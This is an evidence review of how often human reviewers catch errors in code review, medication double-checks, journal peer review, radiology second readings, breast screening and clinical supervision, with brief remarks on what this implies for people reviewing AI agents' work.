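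In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) compared two software errors with the same cause. They asked 146 people, mostly working developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. In both versions of the change, the program failed to check what a user typed in. One version pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command and have the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and developers see it in textbooks and even in cartoons. The other version accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one.

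The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Of the 80 who received the SQL injection, 65% found it. Of the 66 who received the unchecked number, 21% did.

Every participant then learned that the code contained a vulnerability, though not which kind, and those who had missed it could look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In total, 60 of the 146 never found their flaw. Some who succeeded on the second attempt said they had been looking for good programming practice or correct behaviour and hadn't thought about security. A few had noticed the SQL injection the first time but hadn't been confident enough to report it, which in signal detection terms means their threshold was too high.

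Carelessness doesn't explain the result well. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants found, and those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the security flaw. People who reviewed code more often did better, and so did people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. The sample may overstate how well developers in general would do, because only 194 of the 472 people who opened the study's welcome page went any further.

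Reviewers can do badly even when they are asked only to look for security problems. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and those with more experience did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill was probably a difference in how willing they were to report a suspected problem.

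### Medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a risky medicine before anyone gives it. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested this in a simulated emergency. ISMP, an American medication safety organisation, lists the results in its guidance *Independent Double Checks*. Nurses who checked alone caught a wrong vial 54% of the time but a wrong dose only 9% of the time. To check the dose, they had to calculate it from the patient's weight. Nurses who checked in pairs caught every wrong vial but only 33% of the wrong doses.

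That is better than we would expect from two independent checks. If one nurse has a 9% chance of catching a wrong dose, there is a 17% chance that at least one of two nurses working independently will catch it. The pairs may have discussed the dose, or the difference may be due to chance, since only 43 pairs took part.

A larger simulation, published in 2026 with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, gave less encouraging results for a second check. Nurses caught 66% of planted errors when one of them checked and 78% when two checked separately. Two statistically independent checks at 66% would have caught 89%. The improvement came entirely from experienced nurses. Early-career nurses did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, presumably because they counted on their colleague. A company that adds a second approval may likewise weaken both reviews.

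A specific prompt had a much larger effect. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP describes, the second nurse used a checklist, and the planted error was medicine meant for a different patient. The nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not mention the patient's identity and 80% when it included a step to verify it.

ISMP also cites a 2001 experiment in which independent checks found 95% of the errors that researchers had planted in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, regardless of workload. ISMP points out that a second check with that detection rate would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. With the 33% detection rate that Douglass and colleagues found for wrong doses, the error rate would fall only to 6.7%. One explanation for the gap is that comparing a product with an order is easier than recalculating a dose in an emergency.

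On real wards, the second check is often less independent than in an experiment. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says it contains five units of insulin, the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on double-checking, notes that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse worked independently. The evidence from hospitals is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of very mixed quality, 10 of which only observed what hospitals were already doing.

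### Scientific papers

Journal reviewers can miss most of the major errors in a paper, even though they are experts who read the finished manuscript at their own pace. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* on three papers, adding nine major and five minor errors to each. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of academic publishing. The average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

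Soon after training, trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, an organisation concerned with scientific publishing. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may partly have made them more willing to object. Cochrane, which reviews evidence about health care, concluded from the wider research that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. Kogan and colleagues report that attempts to train physicians as observers have also had mixed results.

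### Omissions and errors of reasoning

Several results suggest that reviewers miss omissions and faulty reasoning more often than surface mistakes such as a wrong number. This may be because nothing on the page shows that a test is missing. Nurses caught the wrong vial far more often than the wrong dose. In *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, students on a one-semester writing course got better at spotting surface errors but not at spotting problems with a text as a whole. Peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the gaps in reports of randomised trials, according to a study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. Schroter and colleagues found a rate of 30%, but the difference is weak evidence that gaps are harder to catch, because the gaps were real, not planted, and came from different papers.

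The audit experiments fit this pattern less well. Managers are better than seniors at finding conceptual errors and worse at finding mechanical ones, so the kind of error missed depends partly on who reviews the work. Even Carrasco's inexperienced students found about 17% of the conceptual errors and 10% of the mechanical ones. There were only three errors of one kind and five of the other, though, so the difference could easily reflect the particular errors chosen.

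Some omissions are easy to spot. Anyone who knows where a signature belongs can see that it is missing. Both of the security flaws that Braz and colleagues planted were missing checks, and developers found the well-known one three times as often. The type of error may predict detection less well than whether something prompts the reviewer to look for it, such as a familiar pattern or a line on a form. That would also explain why the structured form and the specific checklist worked so well, though somebody has to foresee an error to include it in either one.

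The specialised audit reviews don't fit this explanation well, because those reviewers knew exactly which kind of error to look for and did worse. The structured form may have added to what physicians would have looked at anyway, while Bamber and Ramsay's instructions narrowed what reviewers looked at, but neither experiment tested whether this explains the difference.

The rates below cannot rank the professions, because each team of researchers chose its own errors.

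| Reviewers and task | Source | Detection rate | Missed most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians watching a filmed resident | Noel and colleagues | 30% of strengths and weaknesses; at least 60% with a structured form | – |
| Auditors reviewing working papers | Gold and colleagues | Rarely above 50% | Depends on the reviewer's rank |
| Accounting students reviewing working papers | Carrasco | About 12% | Mechanical errors, by a small margin |
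| Developers reviewing code | Braz and colleagues | 65% for SQL injection; 21% for an unchecked number | The unchecked number |
| One nurse checking a medicine | Douglass and colleagues | 54% for a wrong vial; 9% for a wrong dose | Wrong doses |
| Two nurses checking a medicine | Douglass and colleagues | 100% for a wrong vial; 33% for a wrong dose | Wrong doses |
| Second nurse using a checklist | ISMP | 15% for a wrong patient; 80% with a specific prompt | Errors the checklist did not mention |
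| Independent check of medication carts and pharmacy orders | ISMP | 95% | – |
| Journal reviewers reading a paper | Schroter and colleagues | About 30% of major errors | – |

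## Second readings in clinics and radiology departments

At many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the scans taken at night and writes a preliminary report. An attending radiologist reads them later, usually the next morning, and issues the final report. Both reports stay on file, so researchers can compare thousands of them without planting errors. The errors are real and no more common than usual, and the reviewers are doing their normal job. But most of these studies can report only a discrepancy rate.

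Doctors act on the preliminary report, so a delay in correcting it is risky. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* gives the example of a patient with a headache whose head scan looks normal to the resident. The emergency doctor sends the patient home. Up to 36 hours later, the attending radiologist finds bleeding inside the skull, and the hospital has to get the patient back.

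### How often the two radiologists disagree

At the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St Louis, residents interpreted 153,420 examinations after hours over two years. Attending radiologists reviewed the work in person with the resident at the end of each shift. They recorded 2,169 discrepancies, a rate of 1.4%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Rates of Critical Discrepancies for On-call Resident Radiologists*. Only ten were critical, but 502 of the patients had left the hospital before the discrepancy was found.

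Other hospitals report rates ten times as high. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examines 993 CT and MRI scans that residents in Nottingham reported overnight during three weeks of 2022. The attending radiologists disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and in 5.6% of cases the difference could have changed the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives almost the same rates for 1,250 CT scans, with 14% disagreement overall and 6% major disagreement.

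Some of the gap comes from what each hospital counted. The St Louis total includes plain X-rays, which are usually simpler to read than CT scans, while Nottingham's covers only CT and MRI at a major trauma centre. But the reviewer's effort probably matters too. In another department, one consultant reviewed every CT scan that residents reported in six months, together with the resident. The consultant found errors in 21.5% of 331 reports, and 10% of the reports contained an error that changed the patient's treatment.

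In St Louis the rate rose with residents' experience, from 1.31% in the third year after medical school to 1.88% in the fifth, and in Nottingham it had no clear relation to seniority. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior residents may get more complex scans. They also suggest that seniors may commit to a diagnosis where a junior would leave the question open, and a reviewer has less to disagree with in a vague report.

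Most of the serious discrepancies are findings that the resident did not mention. In Nottingham, 56 discrepancies could have changed treatment. The resident did not mention the finding in 45 of them and saw but misjudged it in the other 11. At a hospital whose emergency department contacted 686 patients after the second reading, 76% of the errors were failures to see something. Tumours were the most common disease involved (26%), followed by digestive diseases (22%) and neurological ones (15%). In the brain, residents often miss subtle bleeding and small masses.

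Among those 686 patients, misjudged findings were rarer than overlooked ones but more dangerous. A third of the misjudged findings led to a hospital admission, compared with 18% of the overlooked ones. The researchers think residents tend to overlook small signs of mild disease, whereas a disease that is obvious but misdiagnosed may already be advanced.

Dean and colleagues looked again two years later at the 144 cases in which the attending radiologist had disagreed with the resident. They found no documented harm, which they attribute largely to the prompt morning review. But they did not follow up the other 849 cases, so they would not have found any harm caused by errors that both radiologists missed.

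### What a low rate can mean

The 1.4% discrepancy rate in St Louis could mean that the residents were excellent or that the attending radiologists deferred to them. Assume for simplicity that all 2,169 recorded discrepancies were real errors by the residents. If the residents got 1.5% of the examinations wrong, the attending radiologists caught 94% of the errors and missed about 130. If the residents got 10% wrong, the attending radiologists caught 14% of the errors and missed about 13,000.

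A blinded second reading can help separate these possibilities. One meta-analysis pooled 58 studies with 388,123 CT scans. In the 43 studies where the second radiologist knew what the first had written, the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0%. In the five studies that hid the first report, it was 12.1%. With so few blinded studies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%, and those studies may also have used harder scans or stricter definitions. Still, a sixfold difference is hard to explain by definitions alone.

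The same meta-analysis found no reliable difference in major discrepancy rates between the reports of residents (2.2%) and those of fully qualified radiologists (2.9%). Either residents read CT scans about as well as their supervisors, or the discrepancy rate is a poor measure of how accurately people read scans.

A reviewer who has seen the first report probably records too few errors, but a blinded reviewer also records disagreements in which neither radiologist made a clear mistake. In a 2010 experiment by Abujudeh and colleagues, experienced abdominal radiologists re-read CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Some of the differences found in blinded readings therefore arise only because a radiologist can read the same scan differently on different days.

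A British audit comes closer to measuring a real detection rate, because it collected three opinions on many of its scans. *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients* (Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2017) covers 4,931 emergency patients from more than 100 radiology departments. For 1,256 of them, a consultant had added a second report to the first. The researchers instructed an auditor at each hospital, also a consultant, to read the images before looking at either report.

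If the auditors were right, the first reports on those 1,256 patients contained 95 major errors. The second reports corrected 64 of them (67%) and introduced five new ones. Of the 31 errors that remained, the second radiologist repeated 20 and replaced the other 11 with a different diagnosis that the auditor also rejected.

The 67% probably overestimates the share of major errors that consultants catch. A consultant who agreed with the first report may not have written a second one, so reports with no addition could easily include errors that the consultant missed. The tables published with the audit are consistent with this. Howlett and colleagues record there that 7.6% of first reports that later received an addition had major errors, compared with 3.0% of the rest. Those remaining reports contained 109 major errors. If a second radiologist had looked at all of them and noticed none of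 the errors, the detection rate would be 31%. The true rate must be between 31% and 67%, since many of those reports never got a second look.

Some corrections also came too late. The second report corrected a major error in 45 surgical cases, but in 14 of them it was not available before the operation. Only one of those 14 patients was harmed.

Howlett and colleagues also checked the radiologists' reports against what surgeons found. In 510 patients the first report, the second report and the auditor all agreed, but in 39 of them (8%) the surgeon found something else. The gap was especially wide for bowel that had lost its blood supply. The first reports identified 89.5% of these cases when judged by the auditors, but only 72.5% when judged by what surgeons found. Early damage may be hard to see on a scan, so the radiologists weren't necessarily careless. But checking reviewers only against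 another reviewer will miss the errors that all of them make.

Small studies suggest that radiologists tend to miss the same small lumps in the lung. In one study summarised in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018), a single reader found 64% of 457 lumps, two readers together found 79% and three found 87%. If their misses had been independent, two readers would have found 87% and three 95%. The lumps came from only nine patients, but in another small study in the review, one reader found 50% and two found 63%, compared with the 75% expected if their misses were independent.

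### Errors in reports that a consultant has checked

Nanapragasam and colleagues at Newcastle University started with known errors, taking the 100 most recent cases from a discrepancy forum, where radiologists discuss reports that turned out to be wrong. The forum belonged to a service specializing in scans of the brain and nervous system. Residents had drafted 18% of the service's reports for a consultant to check, and consultants had written the other 82% alone. Yet the checked reports accounted for 52 of the 100 errors, according to Health Imaging's *Trainee radiologist reports account for 52% of all errors*.

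Per scan, the error rate of checked reports relative to reports by a consultant alone was therefore

(52 ÷ 18) / (48 ÷ 82) ≈ 4.9

Two doctors apparently did much worse than one. With only 100 errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3.3 to 7.4, but even 3.3 is a large difference. Nanapragasam and colleagues blame confirmation bias. They think the resident's report shapes what the consultant expects to see, and the consultant then overlooks things in plain view.

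Residents may well make more mistakes, but that alone cannot explain the extra errors in the final reports. If a consultant read the scan exactly as if there were no draft and then corrected the draft to match, the final report would contain only the consultant's own errors, however bad the draft was. Extra errors can survive only if the consultant reads differently when there is a draft. The draft might bias the consultant's judgement, as the researchers believe, or a busy consultant who has a draft might just spend two minutes on the scan instead of ten. The researchers recorded the time of day of each scan but not how long the consultant looked at it, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. More time for checking would help if consultants are reading too quickly, but perhaps not if the draft biases their judgement.

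Residents may also have had more difficult scans. Out-of-hours scans made up 18% of the service's work and 36% of its errors, and residents probably reported many of those scans. That accounts for only some of the difference. Even if every out-of-hours error was in a report drafted by a resident, at least 16 of the 52 errors in checked reports came from normal working hours. Daytime scans could also differ in difficulty, in either direction, because a consultant might give a resident the simple ones or the unusual ones that are good for teaching.

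The most serious doubt is about how cases reached the forum, since someone had to notice each error and decide to present it. Errors in residents' reports make good teaching material, and a consultant may find it less embarrassing to present a mistake that two people made. This selection could explain the whole difference if errors in checked reports were 4.9 times as likely to reach the forum as errors in consultants' own reports. If residents' scans were also twice as prone to error, 2.5 times would be enough, which doesn't seem far-fetched. The study gives good reason to suspect that checking a draft is a weaker safeguard than reading the scan, but the 4.9 figure is too unreliable to show how much weaker.

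### Seeing the first reader's decision

Breast screening allows a more direct test of whether a first opinion sways the second. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reader is useful even though the first is an expert. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied a Dutch programme where the second reader did not know the first one's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found 82 more by recalling another 612 women. About one in seven of these extra recalls found a cancer, compared with one in five of the first readers' recalls.

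In England, some screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second reader and others show it. Researchers compared the two arrangements in 1.1 million women at 43 centres, leaving out trainee readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, the second reader recalled 2.3% of the women either way.

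When English second readers could see the first reader's decision, they seem to have followed some decisions to recall women but not decisions to clear them. The centres found about as many cancers with blinding (8.8 per 1,000 women) as without it (8.6), but made fewer unnecessary recalls with blinding. In England a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, so a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall keeps the case from reaching them.

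The comparison is weaker, though, because the centres chose their own arrangement. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although they decided first and so could not have been influenced by the second reader's decision. First readers may have behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres may have differed in other ways.

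A Dutch team ran a more controlled comparison by alternating monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, across 87,487 mammograms. Blinded reading found 83% of the cancers that came to light at screening or in the next two years, compared with 76% for unblinded reading. It also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women.

The two programmes handle disagreement differently, which partly explains the results. In the Dutch one, a recall by either reader was enough, so a second reader who deferred to the first's decision not to recall a woman removed her last chance of a recall. In England, one reader's objection only leads to a discussion, in which the others may overrule it. When the Dutch team later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements, the share of cancers found with blinding fell from 83% to 76%, and the advantage over unblinded reading shrank to about three percentage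 points.

But the rules for settling disagreements cannot explain why the readers behaved so differently. Disagreements accounted for 57% of Dutch recalls with blinding and only 29% without it, a far larger effect than anything in the English data. Objecting alone may have taken more nerve in the Netherlands, where a reader who could see a colleague's opinion had to send a woman for tests against it, with nobody to share the decision. An English reader who objected alone was asking for a third view.

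Nanapragasam and colleagues' explanation holds only if a draft that omits a finding makes the reviewer less likely to see it. The Dutch result supports this, but the English one doesn't. Neither result shows whether this happens with residents' reports, because "no recall" is the usual decision on a mammogram and gives the second reader almost no new information. A resident's report describes what is on the scan and offers an explanation for the patient's symptoms, which the consultant may find much harder to disregard.

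### Who reads second

In Norway, consultant radiologists often ask a colleague to read a scan before finishing the report. *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* (2016) compares the preliminary and final versions of 1,071 such reports from five hospitals. Experienced surgeons judged that 14% had changed in a clinically important way, and four in five of those changes made the finding more serious. In one case, the first radiologist had described a normal recovery from surgery, and the second saw that the newly joined bowel was leaking.

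Important changes were more common when the second reader specialised in the abdomen and less common when the first reader did. This makes sense if reviewers mainly catch errors in areas they know better than the first reader. The same report can therefore look good or bad depending on who checks it.

The rate would probably be lower for ordinary scans, because the first radiologists chose which scans a colleague would read and presumably picked those they were unsure about. Most of the important changes affected only follow-up or further tests. Peter Lauritzen, who led the study, told AuntMinnieEurope that these changes typically came from differences in judgement, with no clear error on either side. He suggested that decisions about follow-up may be "more random than we would like to believe". AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* (2016) reports that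 Norwegian consultants spend an estimated 20 to 25% of their working hours on double reading.

A cleaner comparison comes from an American study of after-hours body CT scans, which Geijer and Geijer include in their review. In their second readings, full members of the abdominal imaging division recorded major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 cases, while radiologists with a secondary role in the division recorded them in 2.0% of 561 cases. The first reports were probably not twice as bad in one group as in the other, so most of the difference must come from the reviewers.

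Where researchers could find out what was wrong with the patient, the specialist was usually right, which suggests that specialists weren't just being fussier. At a children's hospital that re-read scans from elsewhere, specialists had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports. Among the cases with a known final diagnosis, the second interpretation was more accurate 90% of the time. In a similar study of brain and spine scans, the figure was 84%. Cases with a known diagnosis may not be typical, since doctors tend to pursue a diagnosis when something is clearly wrong.

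Specialists don't always find more errors on a second reading. In one study, neuroradiologists re-read 1,081 emergency head scans and found clinically significant errors in only four. The first readers may already have been good at such a common examination, or the neuroradiologists may have deferred to them.

Specialists who check generalists' work find many errors, but there is much less evidence that generalists do when they check specialists' work. This is a reason for caution about relying on people to review output from an AI that is more expert than they are.

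### Judging a patient from the resident's summary

A radiologist who doubts a resident's report can look at the same images, but an attending physician in a clinic often hears only the resident's account of a patient in another room.

Gennis and Gennis (1993), in *Supervision in the outpatient clinic*, measured what attending physicians miss when they rely on a resident's presentation. At a teaching clinic in Milwaukee, attending physicians listened to the presentation and wrote down their views of the diagnosis, the treatment, how ill the patient was and how well the resident had done. Then they saw the patient and answered the same questions again. The second time, they judged the illness to be more serious, gave the resident lower marks and often changed the diagnosis or the treatment.

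The resident had done nothing new between the first marks and the lower ones, so the attending physicians had evidently been grading the presentation at first, and a fluent summary had made the work behind it look better than it was. An engineer who approves a code change after reading the AI agent's neat description of it can make the same mistake.

One weakness of the experiment is that the attending physicians always judged the summary first and the patient second, and people who know they will be asked again may feel they ought to have found something. Nobody independently established which of the two judgements was correct. However, the attending physicians had already heard the resident's version before they saw the patient. If it influenced what they noticed, a physician who had started from scratch might have disagreed with the resident even more.

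Seeing the patient doubled the time that supervision took. The attending physicians thought it was valuable for treatment in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. If they were right, they had to see about four patients for each one whose treatment benefited. That may be worth the time when a patient is sick but not on a routine visit, and the attending physician has to tell which it is from the same summary that tends to make patients sound healthier than they are. Trials that assigned attending physicians to be present more or less often give better evidence on whether patients benefit.

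Even when an attending physician notices a mistake, the correction can be hard to spot. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania videotaped 11 pairs of interns and supervisors in a general medicine clinic and found that the supervisors corrected the interns in complicated, indirect ways that tended to avoid exposing the error. This spares the intern's feelings, but the intern could leave without realising that anything had been wrong, and a researcher who counted only open disagreements would miss the correction.

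## Trials, cohort studies and claims files on how much supervision was given

Hospitals add supervision to reduce harm to patients, but catching more errors does not guarantee less harm. An attending physician may notice a wrong dose only after the patient has taken it, or may catch one that the pharmacist would have stopped anyway. Some researchers have therefore compared outcomes for patients whose doctors had more or less supervision, rather than studying what supervisors notice. In a few cases, they assigned the supervision at random.

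### Attending physicians on morning rounds

Kathleen Finn and colleagues ran one of these trials on the general medical wards of Massachusetts General Hospital over nine months from September 2015. Each of 22 attending physicians worked under two arrangements, in random order. Under the standard arrangement, they saw new patients with the residents and met the residents later in the day to discuss established patients, according to PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019). Under the other, they also joined the residents' morning work rounds on established patients. Because every attending physician worked under both arrangements, a few unusually strict or lax supervisors could not distort the comparison much.

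Five nurses looked for errors by searching medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs, and by asking the ward nurses about problems. Four physicians who did not know which arrangement had been in place then judged each suspected incident. They counted both preventable injuries from medical care and near misses as errors, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2017).

There were 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day) under standard supervision and 91.1 when the attending physician joined rounds. The second rate is 15% lower, but with 1,259 patients the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). Ciarkowski concludes in *Increasing inpatient attending supervision does not decrease medical errors* that having attending physicians on rounds does not improve patient safety.

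The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Calculating back from the P value shows that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 42 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to 9 more. If the extra supervision really cut errors by 15%, a trial of this size would fail to detect it about three times out of four. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about five times as many patients. A 15% cut would be worth having. Patients stayed four and a half days on average, so it would prevent about one error for every 13 patients.

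The definition of an error may also have hidden some of the benefit because it included near misses. If an attending physician on rounds stops a wrong dose before it does harm, and somebody records the near miss, the error count stays the same although the patient is better off. However, Ciarkowski also reports no significant difference in patient safety events.

The trial tested a fairly small addition to supervision, because under both arrangements an attending physician saw each patient on arrival and discussed established patients every day. The trial also began in September, about two months after the new interns started work, so it missed the period when they had the least experience. That may not matter much, since *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) found 19 studies of the start of the training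 year, and only five showed worse results for patients.

The attending physician's presence did change the rounds. Teams spent an average of 202 minutes on established patients either way, but interns spoke for 55 minutes when an attending physician was there and 64 minutes when not. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with an attending physician on rounds, compared with 97% without one. All 20 attending physicians who answered a survey thought well of the quality of care when they had joined rounds, and 16 did when they had stayed away. They may have seen improvements that did not show up in the error count, but people also tend to think well of work they took part in.

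### A specialist in the unit overnight

Many hospitals now keep a senior doctor in the intensive care unit all night so that the sickest patients don't have to wait until morning to see one. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested this in a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. For a year, they randomly assigned each week to have residents work overnight either with an intensivist, a fully qualified specialist in intensive care, or without one. In the weeks without one, the residents could telephone the daytime intensivists at home.

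Of the 1,598 patients, 19% of those who arrived when a specialist was working overnight died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. Having the specialist there did not shorten stays either. The trial was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, but a 10% relative reduction in deaths would still just about fit the data. In a unit with this death rate, that would save one life for every 56 patients. Kerlin and colleagues point out that detecting a benefit that only a few patients receive would take a much larger study.

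The unit expected residents who worked without a specialist to go over every new admission and every critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, in person or by telephone, so they didn't have to decide whether a new patient was worth a call. On a typical night, the intensivists at home took two calls and the fellows (doctors in further training after residency) took another two. On nights when a specialist was in the unit, that doctor typically examined four new patients and two established ones.

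Kerlin and colleagues suggest that a unit run by intensivists all day may gain little from having one at night, and they cite an earlier study of 49 American units that supports this. In the 22 units that did not routinely involve intensivists during the day, having one at night was associated with a lower death rate, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The study found no such association in the 27 units that always involved intensivists during the day. The units had chosen their own staffing, so those with a night intensivist may have been better in other ways. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* also found no clear relation between the type of night cover and deaths.

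### One supervisor, more patients

Both trials added supervision for residents who already had a good deal of it. Hospitals that are short of money or staff are more likely to spread each supervisor over more patients, much as a software company might give one engineer more AI agents to watch. Anaesthesiologists often cover several operations at once while other staff stay with each patient.

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) examines major operations, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals. The researchers used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery. An anaesthesiologist who covered two operations for an hour and four for the next hour would average three.

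Hospitals don't assign these workloads at random, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each patient's chance of having an anaesthesiologist with a given workload, based on the patient's health, the type of operation and the hospital. Then they compared patients who had similar chances but whose anaesthesiologists had covered different numbers of operations. The matched sample had 578,815 patients.

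| Average number of operations covered | Patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

If the heavier workload caused the whole difference between the first and last rows, it harmed one extra patient in every 145, or about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the last row. Trials the size of Finn's could not detect an effect this small. A randomised trial would need roughly 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

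Matching can only account for what the hospitals recorded. A hospital short of anaesthesiologists on a particular day may also be short of nurses or intensive care beds, and patients would then do worse for reasons unrelated to supervision. The bias could also go the other way, because schedulers probably give the busiest anaesthesiologists the simplest operations. If the records capture only part of that difference, the true harm is larger than the table shows.

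The researchers also grouped patients by the number of overlapping operations, regardless of whether a resident or an experienced nurse anaesthetist stayed in the room. The result is therefore evidence about the span of supervision in general, and less about the supervision of trainees. It also does not show why more patients came to harm. Busy anaesthesiologists may have overlooked warning signs or been in another operating theatre when a patient needed them.

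Surgeons sometimes leave junior colleagues to finish the less critical parts of one operation while they start the next. Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* describes a study of 66,430 operations at eight American centres. The researchers compared each surgeon's overlapping operations with that surgeon's others, so differences in skill between surgeons should matter little. They concluded that overlap did not raise the risk for most patients. But among high-risk patients, 5.8% died when operations overlapped and 4.7% when they did not. For coronary bypass surgery, the figures were 4% and 2.2%. The study followed patients only until they left hospital.

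Perhaps a frail patient has less time to wait for the surgeon to come back. Or the surgeon's absence may slightly harm everyone, with the harm large enough to measure only among patients already at high risk.

### Surgical residents who operate alone

Surgery also allows a comparison of residents with and without a supervisor beside them. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Residents performed 8,309 of the operations with a consultant in the operating theatre and 3,056 without one.

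After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death over the next four months was about the same in both groups. However, patients whose surgeon was unsupervised had fewer complications. Of these patients, 1.7% needed another operation, compared with 3.3% of those whose surgeon had a consultant present, and 1.8% developed acute kidney injury, compared with 5%.

The patients in the supervised group were sicker to begin with, and 9.3% of them already had renal failure, compared with 6.1% in the unsupervised group. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the supervised group still had more than twice the risk of kidney injury. A consultant's presence in the operating theatre does not damage kidneys, so the adjustment had evidently not removed the effect of how patients were assigned. Goh and colleagues also think case selection is the likely explanation,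 and they warn that their results do not prove that all residents can work without supervision. The study suggests that these hospitals were good at choosing which operations to leave to residents.

The bias that remained after adjustment in the hip fracture study is also a reason to be careful with the anaesthesia study. That bias was many times larger than the anaesthesia study's adjusted difference between the lightest and heaviest workloads, which was only about 15%. The two teams used different methods and data, so the anaesthesia result may well be sound, but something the hospitals didn't record could also explain a difference of that size.

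American veterans' hospitals record whether the attending surgeon scrubbed in (washed and gowned to take part in the operation). In an analysis of about 1.3 million operations, reported by Physician's Weekly, residents performed 138,750 without a scrubbed attending surgeon. The odds of death in those operations were 3% higher than when attending surgeons operated alone, but the researchers did not regard the difference as real. In another analysis, of 109,707 common general operations, 7% of patients had complications and 1% died whether or not the attending surgeon scrubbed in, according to OR Manager.

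These results are reassuring about the choices attending surgeons make, but they don't show that supervision is useless. A surgeon who hasn't scrubbed in may still be in the room giving advice. And if a resident gets into trouble and the attending surgeon scrubs in to help, the operation counts as supervised, so some of the worst cases could end up in the supervised group because supervision worked.

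In the wider research that van der Leeuw and colleagues reviewed, residents' patients did as well as those of fully qualified doctors in 34 of 43 comparisons, usually with dedicated supervision and extra time for the operation. Two studies found worse results when residents had no supervision. Many of the comparisons were small.

### What reviews of supervision count

Systematic reviews are more favourable to supervision than the trials are, partly because they count other kinds of success. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) reviewed 17 studies of doctors, nurses and other health workers. Supervision improved how staff worked, for example whether they followed guidelines, in 12 of the 14 studies that measured this. Only six studies measured patients' health, and three of those found an improvement. In three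 studies of patients' experience of their care, supervision made no difference.

Eight of the 17 studies compared the same staff before and after supervision began, so anything else that improved results in the meantime would be counted as an effect of supervision. Only three were randomised trials. Several of the clearest improvements came from African clinics that introduced regular supervision for work such as HIV treatment or antenatal care, which is a much bigger change than adding an attending physician to rounds in Boston.

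The review also includes supervision given too late to help the patient being treated. Some hospitals had teams go over their performance with a more experienced colleague after trying to restart a patient's heart. The teams became better at chest compressions. In a study of 119 children, more of the patients treated after the change had a good neurological outcome, but a study of 746 adults found no such improvement. This supervision works as training, so its value can't be measured by counting the errors a supervisor catches.

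Results for supervisors who are present during the work depend on the setting. In two of the studies, direct supervision made residents more likely to follow guidelines for emergency care, including one on when to avoid operating on an injured spleen. In an outpatient clinic, it changed neither the care nor the patients' health. Snowdon and colleagues summarise an earlier review that linked supervision to fewer deaths and other bad outcomes in high-risk invasive procedures such as surgery.

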